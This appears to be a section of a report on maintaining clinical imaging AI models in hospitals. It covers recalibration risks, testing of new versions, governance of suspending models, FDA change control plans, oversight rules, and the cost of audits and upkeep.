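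Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and chest X-rays from different hospitals. They looked for ways to keep models calibrated in a new setting without using any data from it. Averaging several models helped, as did starting from a foundation model. For single models, the best method was to add some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data. But methods that improved calibration in new settings often made it worse in the original one. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor whether it uses these techniques, but would still have to check the risk scores on its own patients.

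### Chasing noise

Recalibrating on too few patients can make a good model worse. If a hospital recalibrates the nodule model on 200 patients, of whom 20 have a nodule, chance alone could change a correct risk estimate of 20% to anything from 12% to 31%. If the hospital repeats this every month, the estimates will keep changing even though neither the model nor the patients have changed.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports a simulation in which, when the event rate was constant, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. When the rate was rising or falling, the unchanged model's predictions became less accurate with each period, and updating helped. The lung transplant model benefited from frequent recalibration because the death rate was falling.

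A hospital can reduce the risk by updating only when there is a clear error. For the COVID-19 models, the researchers used the latest 2,000 patients and recalibrated only if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. Testing the new setting on patients not used to choose it, as in Aberdeen, also helps, as does keeping the old setting unless the new one is clearly better.

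### Hiding a fault

A new threshold can also make a technical fault look fixed. Suppose that after a scanner update, the nodule model receives the wrong image series for 20% of chest CTs and gives each of those scans a score of 1%. At the usual threshold of 40%, the model now catches 64 of the 100 nodules instead of 80.

If staff lower the threshold to 10%, the model catches 76 nodules, and the audit looks almost normal. But false alarms rise from 56 to 164, and the model still can't find any of the 20 nodules in the misdirected scans. Correcting the routing would let it catch 80 nodules again, with 70 false alarms.

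*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* says that calibration methods work when the model's ranking is still reliable, but can't repair a change in what the inputs mean. Staff therefore need to find the cause and measure the AUC before they change anything. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* likewise advises measuring a model's performance on the new patients before updating it. In Aberdeen, the researchers knew to set two thresholds because they had first traced the jump to a software version.

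### Uneven effects across groups

A single correction for all patients mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for each patient in a group that is 90% men. The true risk is 8% for the men and 12% for the women, so the average is 8.4%. Recalibration lowers everyone's predicted risk to 8.4%. The predictions for men are now almost right, but those for women, which were correct before, are 3.6 percentage points too low.

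Davis and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.7 million operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals, where 91% of the patients were men. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models until 2023. Whenever a model's calibration got worse, an automatic system recalibrated it for all patients together. The system recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

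The effects on different groups varied:

- For readmission, recalibration brought the gap in accuracy between men and women back to about its original size.
- For pneumonia, calibration improved more for men than for women, so the gap in calibration was wider in later years than if nobody had updated the model.
- Also for pneumonia, accuracy had fallen faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved it for both but did not close the gap.

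Recalibrating the readmission model also lowered its sensitivity below its original level. Before recalibration, the model had come to overestimate risk, so more patients crossed the fixed 8.8% threshold, including more of those who were later readmitted. Correcting the risks removed some of these alerts. A hospital that recalibrates its scores should recheck sensitivity, overall and in each major group, and reconsider whether the threshold still suits its needs.

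Correcting each group separately would avoid the problem in the example, but each group would need enough cases of its own. Even with 1.7 million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few patients to compare any racial groups other than Black and White.

### When alerts change the outcome

A model that helps patients can look badly calibrated. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients on a ward a 40% risk of getting worse, and the threshold for an alert is 30%. Without extra care, 40 of them would get worse, so the prediction is correct. The alerts prompt doctors to treat these patients early, which prevents half the cases, so only 20 get worse.

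An audit would find that the model predicts twice the true risk and that 80 of its 100 alerts were false alarms. If staff recalibrate the model, the next 100 such patients each score 20%, which is below the alert threshold. Without an alert, no one treats them early, and 40 get worse. The next audit then finds the predicted risks too low, and staff reverse the correction.

*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a heart risk model called T-MACS, notes that using the model changes both the mix of patients and the link between their test results and outcomes, so the model's measured performance falls. The plan doesn't measure the size of this effect.

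The problem mainly affects models that predict something doctors can prevent, such as cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care. Marking a nodule on a CT scan doesn't change whether the nodule is there, although it may influence who gets a biopsy. Alerts can also have the opposite effect on the figures, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that researchers later count as evidence of sepsis.

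The safest data for recalibration come from silent mode, when no one has acted on the scores, but those data go out of date. Leaving out the patients whom doctors treated early doesn't fix later data, because those patients tend to be the sickest. A hospital could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, but that is hard to justify if staff already believe the alerts work.

Staff can also compare patients just below the alert threshold with those just above it. If patients with a score of 29% still get worse about 29% of the time, but those with a score of 31% do so only 16% of the time, the alerts are probably preventing harm, because ordinary drift would usually affect both groups about equally. If the alerts are preventing harm, recalibrating the model to match the observed outcomes would take alerts away from the patients they are helping.

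## Updating or withdrawing a model, and who may decide

Recalibration can't help a model that no longer ranks patients well, or one that fails on a particular scanner. The hospital then has to restrict the model, get a retrained version, replace it or withdraw it. The hospital can take some of these steps on its own authority, but usually only the manufacturer can retrain a commercial product, and the regulator may have to approve the retrained version.

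### The options and the test each one needs

| Option | When it suits | Who can do it | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | The model still meets its pass marks | Hospital | Accuracy, at the next planned audit |
| Restrict | It fails only on some scanners or patients | Hospital | Routing, and accuracy on the remaining scans |
| Reset the threshold | It ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | Often the manufacturer | The new threshold, on patients not used to choose it |
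| Retrain | Its ranking has got worse | Manufacturer | Old and new versions on the same scans, then a silent run |
| Replace | Another product does better locally | Hospital | Everything, as for a first purchase |
| Withdraw | It does more harm than good, or nobody uses it | Hospital | Whether the department works safely without it |

Restricting a model is usually the quickest remedy, because staff only have to change a routing rule. If the nodule model fails on one new CT scanner, the hospital can stop sending it scans from that machine. Staff then check that the rule works and tell radiologists which scans the model no longer reads, so that nobody mistakes a missing mark for a negative result. The model's PPV may also change if the disease rate is different among the remaining patients.

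Retraining is harder to arrange unless the hospital builds its own models, as the Mayo Clinic does. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

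Withdrawing a model also carries a risk, because clinicians may miss findings it would have caught. At Guy's, the lung clot software found 11 clots that were missing from the original reports. If a model sorts the reading list, the hospital also needs another way to order the list as soon as the model is switched off.

### Who can switch a model off

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that each practice set up a governance group to oversee its models, from selection to retirement. The group should include at least one imaging physician, and a member who has asked for a product should stay out of the decision on it. The group should record in advance what would make it return to an earlier version or retire the model, and decide who has the authority to take a model offline. For children, the College suggests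 specific rules for when to stop using a model, for example when staff keep overriding its results or when children's scans repeatedly go to the wrong model.

Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, also urges hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the model immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. A radiologist can override a mark while reading a scan. Reasonable suspicion can be enough to suspend the model, but someone who can make that decision must be reachable at night. Bringing the model back requires evidence that the fault is gone, so it makes sense to leave that decision to the governance group.

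The Royal College of Radiologists lists a fall in sensitivity, or more disagreement between the model and radiologists, as possible grounds for suspending a model while staff review it. A hospital can set a numerical threshold for suspension. For example, it could suspend a model with a sensitivity of 90% if the model misses 5 or more of 20 consecutive confirmed cases.

| True sensitivity | Chance of suspension |
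| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

This rule would stop a badly broken model and would seldom suspend a good one. But it would miss most falls to 80%, which only a larger audit can detect reliably. The 4% applies to a single batch of 20 cases, so a hospital that keeps checking new batches will eventually suspend a good model by chance.

### A new version needs a new test

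A local test applies only to the version the hospital tested. In the Royal College's lung nodule example, the old and new versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up for about 20% of patients. The Royal College doesn't report which version was more accurate, so the update could have made patients' care better or worse.

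Updating measurement software can also distort how fast a nodule appears to grow, which doctors use to help judge it. If the old version measured a nodule at 100 cubic millimetres last year and the new version measures it at 130 this year, the nodule appears to have grown by 30%, even if the entire difference comes from the software. Staff can check for this by running the new version on last year's scan.

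Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model, on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 means a high risk of cancer. The AUC rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1. AuntMinnieEurope reports how many cancers moved in or out of the top score:

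| | 10 with both versions | 10 with the new one only | 10 with the old one only | 10 with neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds (200) | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

The new version was clearly better on cancers that radiologists had found at screening, gaining 58 and losing 11. But both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious of 3 of those 11, so some of the lost cancers were visible to people. Among the 200 cancers found between screening rounds, the number with the top score of 10 barely changed, from 90 to 89, even though 47 cancers moved in or out of that score. A hospital that compared only the totals would have missed these changes.

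Larsen and colleagues used past examinations, so no radiologist acted on either version's scores. They say the net benefit of using AI in practice remains unknown.

### Comparing two versions cheaply

A hospital can compare versions in the same way, and it doesn't need to check every scan. Patients whom both versions flag, or whom neither flags, make no difference to the comparison:

new true positives − old true positives = ill patients flagged only by the new version − ill patients flagged only by the old version

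The same holds for false positives. If the hospital runs both versions on 1,000 recent chest CTs and they disagree on 5%, a radiologist has to review only 50 scans to learn which version finds more nodules and which raises more false alarms. The review doesn't show how many nodules both versions miss.

The hospital can also reuse the confirmed cases from its first local test to check an update. Suppose the old version caught 125 of 139 nodules. The new version misses 10 of those 125 but catches 6 of the 14 that the old one missed, so it catches 121. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the hospital couldn't conclude that the update had done harm. If the new version instead missed 14 of the 125 and caught only 2 of the other 14, that probability would be about 0.2%, and the hospital would have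 good reason to refuse the update.

The stored scans should come from scanners the hospital still uses, and they must not have been used to train the new version. Staff also need access to both versions at once. That may be impossible if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and replaces the old version without warning.

The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version and to describe any change in performance for particular patient groups. It also calls for extra user training after each update. The Royal College suggests asking suppliers whether they retest after an update and whether they help hospitals do the same. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the hospital can still make advance notice and access to the old version conditions of the purchase.

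### Predetermined change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer can't always release an improved model as soon as it is ready. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again if a change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

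A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the changes the manufacturer plans to make, and how the device should perform after each one.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the pass marks.
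- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the listed changes without another application. The plan doesn't cover a retrained model that fails a pass mark. Selling that model would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

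Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated model had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers had to keep all test patients out of the training data and show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any patient group they compared.

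Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), of which 15 were in radiology. That paper probably covers only some of that year's devices, since Dabek and colleagues' total averages about 265 a year.

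A plan also doesn't guarantee that hospitals will hear about an update directly. Among the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% used new labels or instructions for use and only 30% used direct messages to customers, with some using more than one method (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). A hospital that doesn't reread the instructions could use a new version for months while relying on a test of the old one.

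Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. In a case like Aberdeen's, a plan that listed new thresholds for new scanner software could speed up the correction. But easier updates also mean more versions, and the hospital needs to check each one locally. Only the manufacturer may change the model under a plan, so the hospital still can't retrain it.

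### What the FDA is doing about monitoring

The FDA has gradually extended its attention from approval to daily use. Its 2025 draft guidance discusses how manufacturers should monitor for drift and respond to safety problems after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The FDA's August 2026 request for comments on generative AI devices also covered monitoring. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

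ECRI (2026) announced the most concrete step on 3 December, a contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. 康 (2026) reports that volunteer hospitals will supply 12 months of data and that ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory. The results will go into a public online dashboard for regulators, manufacturers and hospitals. When Schabacker described the contract in November, he gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

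A public record of results across hospitals would help buyers who now have little beyond the manufacturer's figures. But participation is voluntary, and the hospitals that volunteer probably have more informatics staff than average, so the dashboard could make devices look better than they perform at hospitals with fewer staff. The contract doesn't oblige other hospitals to monitor anything.

### What is law and what is voluntary

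| Rule or standard | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK software inventory | Hospitals and other imaging providers | Law |
| British surveillance regulations of 2024 | Manufacturers | Law |
| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | Manufacturers and hospitals | Law, but postponed |
| US change control plan | Manufacturers | Optional, but binding once the manufacturer uses it |
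| Joint Commission guidance | US healthcare organisations | Voluntary |
| American College of Radiology practice parameter | Imaging practices | Voluntary |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | Imaging facilities | Voluntary, with pilots due in 2027 |

The UK inventory rule requires hospitals to record only the company, brand name, version and installation years of each product. It doesn't require an accuracy test. The surveillance regulations require manufacturers to monitor each device throughout its life, in proportion to its risk. A safety standard called DCB0160 requires NHS hospitals to satisfy themselves that their suppliers do this.

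The EU's AI Act will go further once its duties for high-risk systems take effect. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 26 will then require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, assign trained people to oversee them and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A hospital that has reason to think a system is dangerous will have to stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

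In the US, the main standards for how hospitals manage AI are voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes this guidance as a checklist of seven elements for using AI responsibly.

The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter at its annual meeting but does not intend it to set a legal standard of care and warns against using it in lawsuits. The parameter may still carry some weight in court, since it cites an Arizona case in which a judge wrote in a concurring opinion that such professional standards are useful for deciding what care a patient was owed.

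On 1 December 2026 the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme based on the practice parameter. The programme will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Assessors will look at how a facility tests, connects and monitors its models, trains its staff, and secures its data. Accreditation will therefore show that a facility has sound procedures, but it won't show that each of its models is accurate.

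Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that an earlier recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, had attracted 22 health systems with 965 facilities. They averaged about 44 facilities each, so the early participants were mostly large organisations. Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reports that the American College of Radiology's Council is expected to approve the formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

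### The case for stricter duties

Voluntary standards leave it to each hospital to find and replace a poor model, and many are slow to do so. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model almost three years after a better version came out. If they had been required to review each model regularly, they would at least have had to justify keeping it.

Weak evidence before sale is another reason to impose duties afterwards. Lunde found that only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and argues that clearance alone shouldn't count as readiness for use. If few devices are tested for their effect on patients before sale, hospitals are the first place where problems can be found.

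A duty to audit is still needed when a radiologist checks the model's output. Schabacker points out that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every image without knowing how often that clinician catches a serious error.

### The case that duties would burden small hospitals

A strict rule could be impossible for a small hospital to follow. Suppose the law required a new estimate of sensitivity, to within 5 percentage points, after every update. A hospital with 20 positive scans a year would need seven years for each estimate. If the manufacturer released a new version every year, the hospital could not finish testing one before the next arrived. It would have to stop using the model or pay someone else to test it, even if the model worked well.

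Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes extra monitoring only for devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause real harm, with general safety rules for medical devices covering the rest. This would save hospitals a lot of work on low-risk products, but much depends on what counts as unpredictable. Mia's recall rate tripled in Aberdeen after the scanner upgrade even though the software hadn't changed, so a rule based only on the software's own behaviour would have exempted it.

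The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers as well as health systems, and the letter concerns generative AI, so it is weak evidence about the burden of checking a single-task model. The letter does ask the FDA to consider whether rules are workable for the hospitals that must follow them.

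The Royal College recommends regular audits for high-risk uses and lighter checks elsewhere, so that monitoring doesn't cancel out the time that AI saves. Where a hospital lacks the software for large audits, the College says that a targeted manual review can give equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. This claim is too optimistic if staff review only the scans that the model marked.

The burden on small hospitals also depends on which duties fall to manufacturers. If manufacturers had to announce each update, report results by scanner and keep the old version available for comparison, a small hospital could do a useful check with a few dozen scans. The American College already accepts that one person may fill several roles and that a vendor or regional group may provide some staff. Any hospital can keep an inventory of its models and name someone who may switch one off. Requiring every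 hospital to measure sensitivity precisely after each update would favour the largest ones, which have the most cases and staff.

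## What each model costs to maintain

In 2026 *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published a systematic review of the economics of imaging AI, led by Isabel Molwitz of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. Of 1,879 studies from nearly 15 years, only 1% put a figure on costs or savings, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*. Eliot Siegel, who co-wrote an accompanying commentary, said that current economic models "largely ignore the total cost of ownership", including IT integration, cybersecurity, training and local validation. A hospital has to pay for all of these, so it will probably save less than published studies report.

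Morse, Bagley and Shah (2020), in *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care*, called deployment cost an underappreciated barrier and proposed three criteria for estimating it early. In 2019, *Machine Learning in Health Care* reported that one US institution had spent $220,000, not including upkeep, to develop, validate and integrate a single tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis.

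### Costs per model and shared costs

*To buy or not to buy* recommends asking about installation, the yearly licence, maintenance fees, future updates and the hospital's own staff time. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend two owners for each model, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the software, even if a vendor supplies the product. They also recommend a separate team to oversee the owners. The hospital can share other things between all its models, such as the governance committee and the inventory.

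| Cost | What makes it grow | Published figure for hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Models, and often scans or sites | Estimates |
| Keeping the connection working | Models and sites | None |
| Accuracy audits | Findings and sites | Measured for risk models only |
| Investigating alarms | Models, sites and indicators | None |
| Testing updates | Versions, findings and sites | None |
| Security reviews | Models and versions | None |
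| Training | Models and staff turnover | None |
| Governance committee and inventory | Shared, grows slowly | None |
| Platform and data staff | Shared, grows in steps | A few examples, not for imaging |

"None" means that no hospital appears to have published a measured yearly cost for an imaging model. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025) also notes that there is little solid data on how much AI adds to a healthcare organisation's spending.

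Hospitals may also focus more on launching AI tools than on checking them afterwards. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has a committee to assess new AI tools, but that checks 18 months after launch are much weaker.

### Published figures

*Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts the licence for one radiology application at roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, excluding deployment costs. Twenty licences at those prices would cost €200,000 to €2 million a year.

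Figures for the rest are less reliable. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* (2025) estimates that a hospital would spend $100,000 to $500,000 on setting up a model, including licences, and $20,000 to $100,000 a year on software maintenance. Staff training, quality checks and tests after updates cost extra. These are broad estimates, not figures from one hospital's accounts. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a technologist at a Swedish hospital speaks of "millions" for licences and hardware, without giving a currency.

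Manufacturers also pay for monitoring. *Beyond Ethics* (2025) used interviews with managers at AI startups to estimate the cost of developing a simple imaging product, such as software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. The estimate was $3.44 million in total, including $40,000 for performance monitoring and $20,000 for drift alerts. A hospital can't use these figures for its own budget, because they don't include the time its staff spend checking cases.

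*Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of language-model costs that a vendor's bill leaves out. One US health system gave a note-writing tool to more than 2,400 clinicians and needed a team of ten to install it, train users and fix problems. Another organisation, which ran a model on its own computers, paid salaries above $100,000 a year and more than $200,000 for servers. Natarajan and colleagues add that a hospital may get a lower price by giving the vendor rights to patient data, in which case the bill understates what the hospital gives up.

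Economic evaluations often report only the net result, from which a hospital can't work out how much to budget for upkeep. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognostic Stratification of Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes an Italian study in which adding AI to MRI checks for liver cancer raised costs by a net €5,000 per 1,000 patients.

Keller, Schuessler and colleagues (2025) did include upkeep in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*, but they had to assume its cost. They modelled a tool, not yet in use, that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay. Their budget covers yearly audits, software updates and training, as well as a quarter of a nurse's time to sort the alerts and half of a more senior clinician's time to arrange follow-up.

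The paper reports savings of $910,000 in the first year, $9.46 million a year by the sixth, and $31.11 million in total. The last two figures appear to be wrong. About 400 of the 2,177 patients treated each year would need acute care, at a total cost of about $6.9 million, so the tool couldn't save $9.46 million in a year. The paper's formulas produce running totals. Six running totals that rise evenly from $910,000 to $9.46 million add up to $31.11 million, so the saving over all six years is probably $9.46 million.

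On that reading, the tool saves about $1.7 million in each later year, and setting it up costs about $800,000 more than a year of maintenance. The savings are calculated for Medicare, the US public insurer, so a hospital could pay for the upkeep while Medicare kept the savings.

### The time Stanford spent on an audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) contains the best measurement of audit time. The Stanford team recorded the hours spent on each task while auditing two models. The models use health records to predict which patients may die within a year, so that doctors can discuss end-of-life care with them. To avoid waiting a year for outcomes, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if each patient died within one or two years.

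The primary care audit covered one model and 338 patients, and took 145 hours:

| Task | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Arranging chocolates for doctors who were asked to take part | 26 |
| Choosing patients and contacting their doctors | 25 |
| Calculating the sample size | 25 |
| Getting ethics approval | 9 |
| Doctors' answers, and recording them | 9 |
| Surveying the staff who would decide on the model | 8 |
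| Extracting the scores and presenting the results | 2 |

Judging the patients took only 9 of the 145 hours. Lu and colleagues spent 45 hours rewriting code and slides, so repeating the work without that rewriting would take about 100 hours.

The audits took 88 hours in cancer wards and 111 hours in general hospital wards. Audits in all three settings took 344 hours in total, and each took eight to ten months from start to finish. *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* (Scientific American, 2025) gives 115 hours as the total for auditing both models, but that is the average per setting.

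In an imaging audit, radiologists take longer to review a CT scan than a doctor takes to answer one question about a familiar patient, but the hospital may already have a report or biopsy result for each scan. The Stanford figures are most useful for showing that reviewing cases can be a small part of an audit.

### A hypothetical workload

Suppose a hospital reviews 200 cases a quarter for each imaging model, at three minutes per case. That is 10 hours a quarter, or 40 hours a year. For 20 models it is 800 hours, about half of a full-time job if a working year has 1,700 hours. The total depends heavily on how long each case takes:

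| Minutes per case | 5 models | 20 models | 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 hours | 267 hours | 667 hours |
| 3 | 200 hours | 800 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 10 | 667 hours | 2,667 hours | 6,667 hours |

One minute might be enough to compare a mark with a clear report, but ten would be more realistic if an expert has to reread a whole CT scan.

Alarms and updates add to this work. In the earlier control chart example, weekly checks on 20 models produced about 14 false alarms a year with limits at three standard errors, and 260 at the 5% level. At four hours per investigation, false alarms would take about 56 hours a year with the stricter limits. With the looser limits they would take about 1,040 hours, more than the audits take.

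If each model also gets one update a year, staff might spend 10 hours per update running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 scans and 2.5 hours reviewing 50 disagreements. For 20 models, that adds 250 hours a year, bringing the total to about 1,100 hours with the stricter alarm rule and 2,100 with the looser one.

These totals leave out data extraction, analysis, meetings, security and training. At Stanford, repeating the primary care audit would take about 11 hours in total for every hour spent judging patients and recording answers. At that ratio, the 800 hours of case review would become almost 9,000 hours, or five full-time jobs. A routine audit should take far less time, since staff can reuse the code and don't have to repeat the sample size calculation. The total for a hospital with 20 models is probably well above 800 hours and well below 9,000, but nobody appears to have measured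 it.

At an assumed €100 an hour, the 40 hours of case review would cost €4,000 a year per model, less than half the price of the cheapest licence in the range above. A hospital that can afford this may still not have the radiologists to do the work. Guy's did not have the money or the radiologists for a larger lung clot test.

Skipping the checks can harm patients. Scientific American describes a model at the University of Pennsylvania that prompts doctors to talk to cancer patients about their wishes for treatment and the end of life. A routine check showed that the model had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic at predicting death. It had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation, so some patients may have had chemotherapy they didn't need.

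### How the work grows

The number of models is only one part of the workload. Here are three invented arrangements, with one update a year for each model:

| Arrangement | Connections | Accuracy figures to check | Update tests a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 single-task models at one hospital | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One model for 20 findings at one hospital | 1 | 20 | 1, covering 20 findings |
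| 20 single-task models at three hospitals | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A broader model also requires fewer contracts and security reviews than several narrow ones. Staff can check several common findings on the same scans, but they still have to search separately for confirmed cases of each rare finding.

The third row assumes that the hospitals have different systems and scanners, which is often true. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that hospital trusts in an English chest imaging programme often had to repeat the integration one by one. But some connections are cheap, such as the one for Montreal's second heart model.

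Benefits usually grow more slowly than the number of models, because a sensible hospital buys the most useful one first. The head of a company that sells software for combining AI results told Imaging Technology News that a second tool brings a smaller gain than the first but adds another integration, stream of alerts and score. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. If the tenth model costs as much to maintain as the first but helps a tenth as many patients, the hospital pays ten times as much in maintenance per patient helped.

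### Rare findings and small hospitals

Most upkeep costs the same whether a model finds two cases a year or 200. Suppose a model has a fixed licence fee of €20,000 a year and needs €4,000 of case review. For every ten patients who have the condition, it finds one whom radiologists would have missed.

| Scans a year | Share with the finding | Patients with it | Extra findings a year | Cost of each |
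| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 20 | €1,200 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 2 | €12,000 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 2 | €12,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 | €120,000 |

In the last row, the model adds one finding every five years. The hospital also learns very little from its audits because there are only about two positive cases a year. An extra finding may still be worth €12,000 if it prevents a death or a disabling stroke, but is less likely to be if it is a harmless nodule.

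RSNA reports that Molwitz advises hospitals to prefer fixed prices to paying per use. Fixed prices suit a busy hospital, but a small one may do better paying per scan. At €1 a scan, the hospital with 2,000 scans would pay €2,000 for the licence instead of €20,000, and each extra finding in the third row would cost €3,000. Case review would then be two-thirds of the total. Natarajan and colleagues warn that vendors can define and change the units they charge for, so a pay-per-use contract should define one use.

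Larger hospitals also did better in a cost model from Calgary. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, estimated the costs and savings of AI that detects blocked brain arteries on CT scans of stroke patients. They included the cost of both developing and running the software, and allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes. Under their expected assumptions, savings matched costs at about 3,992 patients a year.

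If total costs were the same at any volume, a hospital with 5,000 patients a year would recover 125% of its spending, and one with 1,000 would recover 25%. But some costs rise with the number of patients, and a hospital that buys a finished product doesn't pay for development in the same way, so its break-even point could be quite different. Idoko and colleagues also found that the result depends on how long staff take to verify the AI's output. The calculation covers only money, and a small hospital with no specialist on duty at night might still want the software.

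## Whether maintenance slows the uptake of imaging AI

A hospital may decide against a model if it expects the upkeep to cost more than the model is worth. It is hard to tell how often this happens, partly because published uptake figures may be counts of hospitals that own a model, radiologists who use one, or scans a model has processed.

These counts can differ widely. Suppose a hospital with 20 radiologists does 100,000 scans a year. It buys one stroke model, which runs on 2,000 of those scans, all read by the same 5 radiologists. The hospital would count as an AI user in a survey of hospitals, but uptake would be 25% in a survey of its radiologists and 2% in a count of its scans.

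### How much hospitals use imaging AI

In 2022, 44% of 491 US hospitals said they used imaging AI on patients, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology*. Of the hospitals with FDA-cleared products, 82% had only one or two. About 16% of the hospitals contacted took part, so the true share could have been lower if hospitals using AI were more likely to respond.

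Newer surveys give higher figures but cover narrower groups. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the US departments surveyed used AI, mostly for stroke. *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 90% of 43 US health systems surveyed had at least partly deployed imaging AI. A system with ten hospitals counts as a user even if only one of them has a model, so the 90% isn't comparable with the 44%.

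Another common US figure covers predictive models built into the health record, such as those that predict readmissions or missed appointments, rather than imaging AI. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, used an American Hospital Association survey to report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in use in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The Association's main annual survey first asked about AI in its 2024 edition, released in 2026. According to *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals*, 58% of not-for-profit hospitals answered at least one of the AI questions, compared with 25% to 31% of for-profit ones, so the results may not represent for-profit hospitals well.

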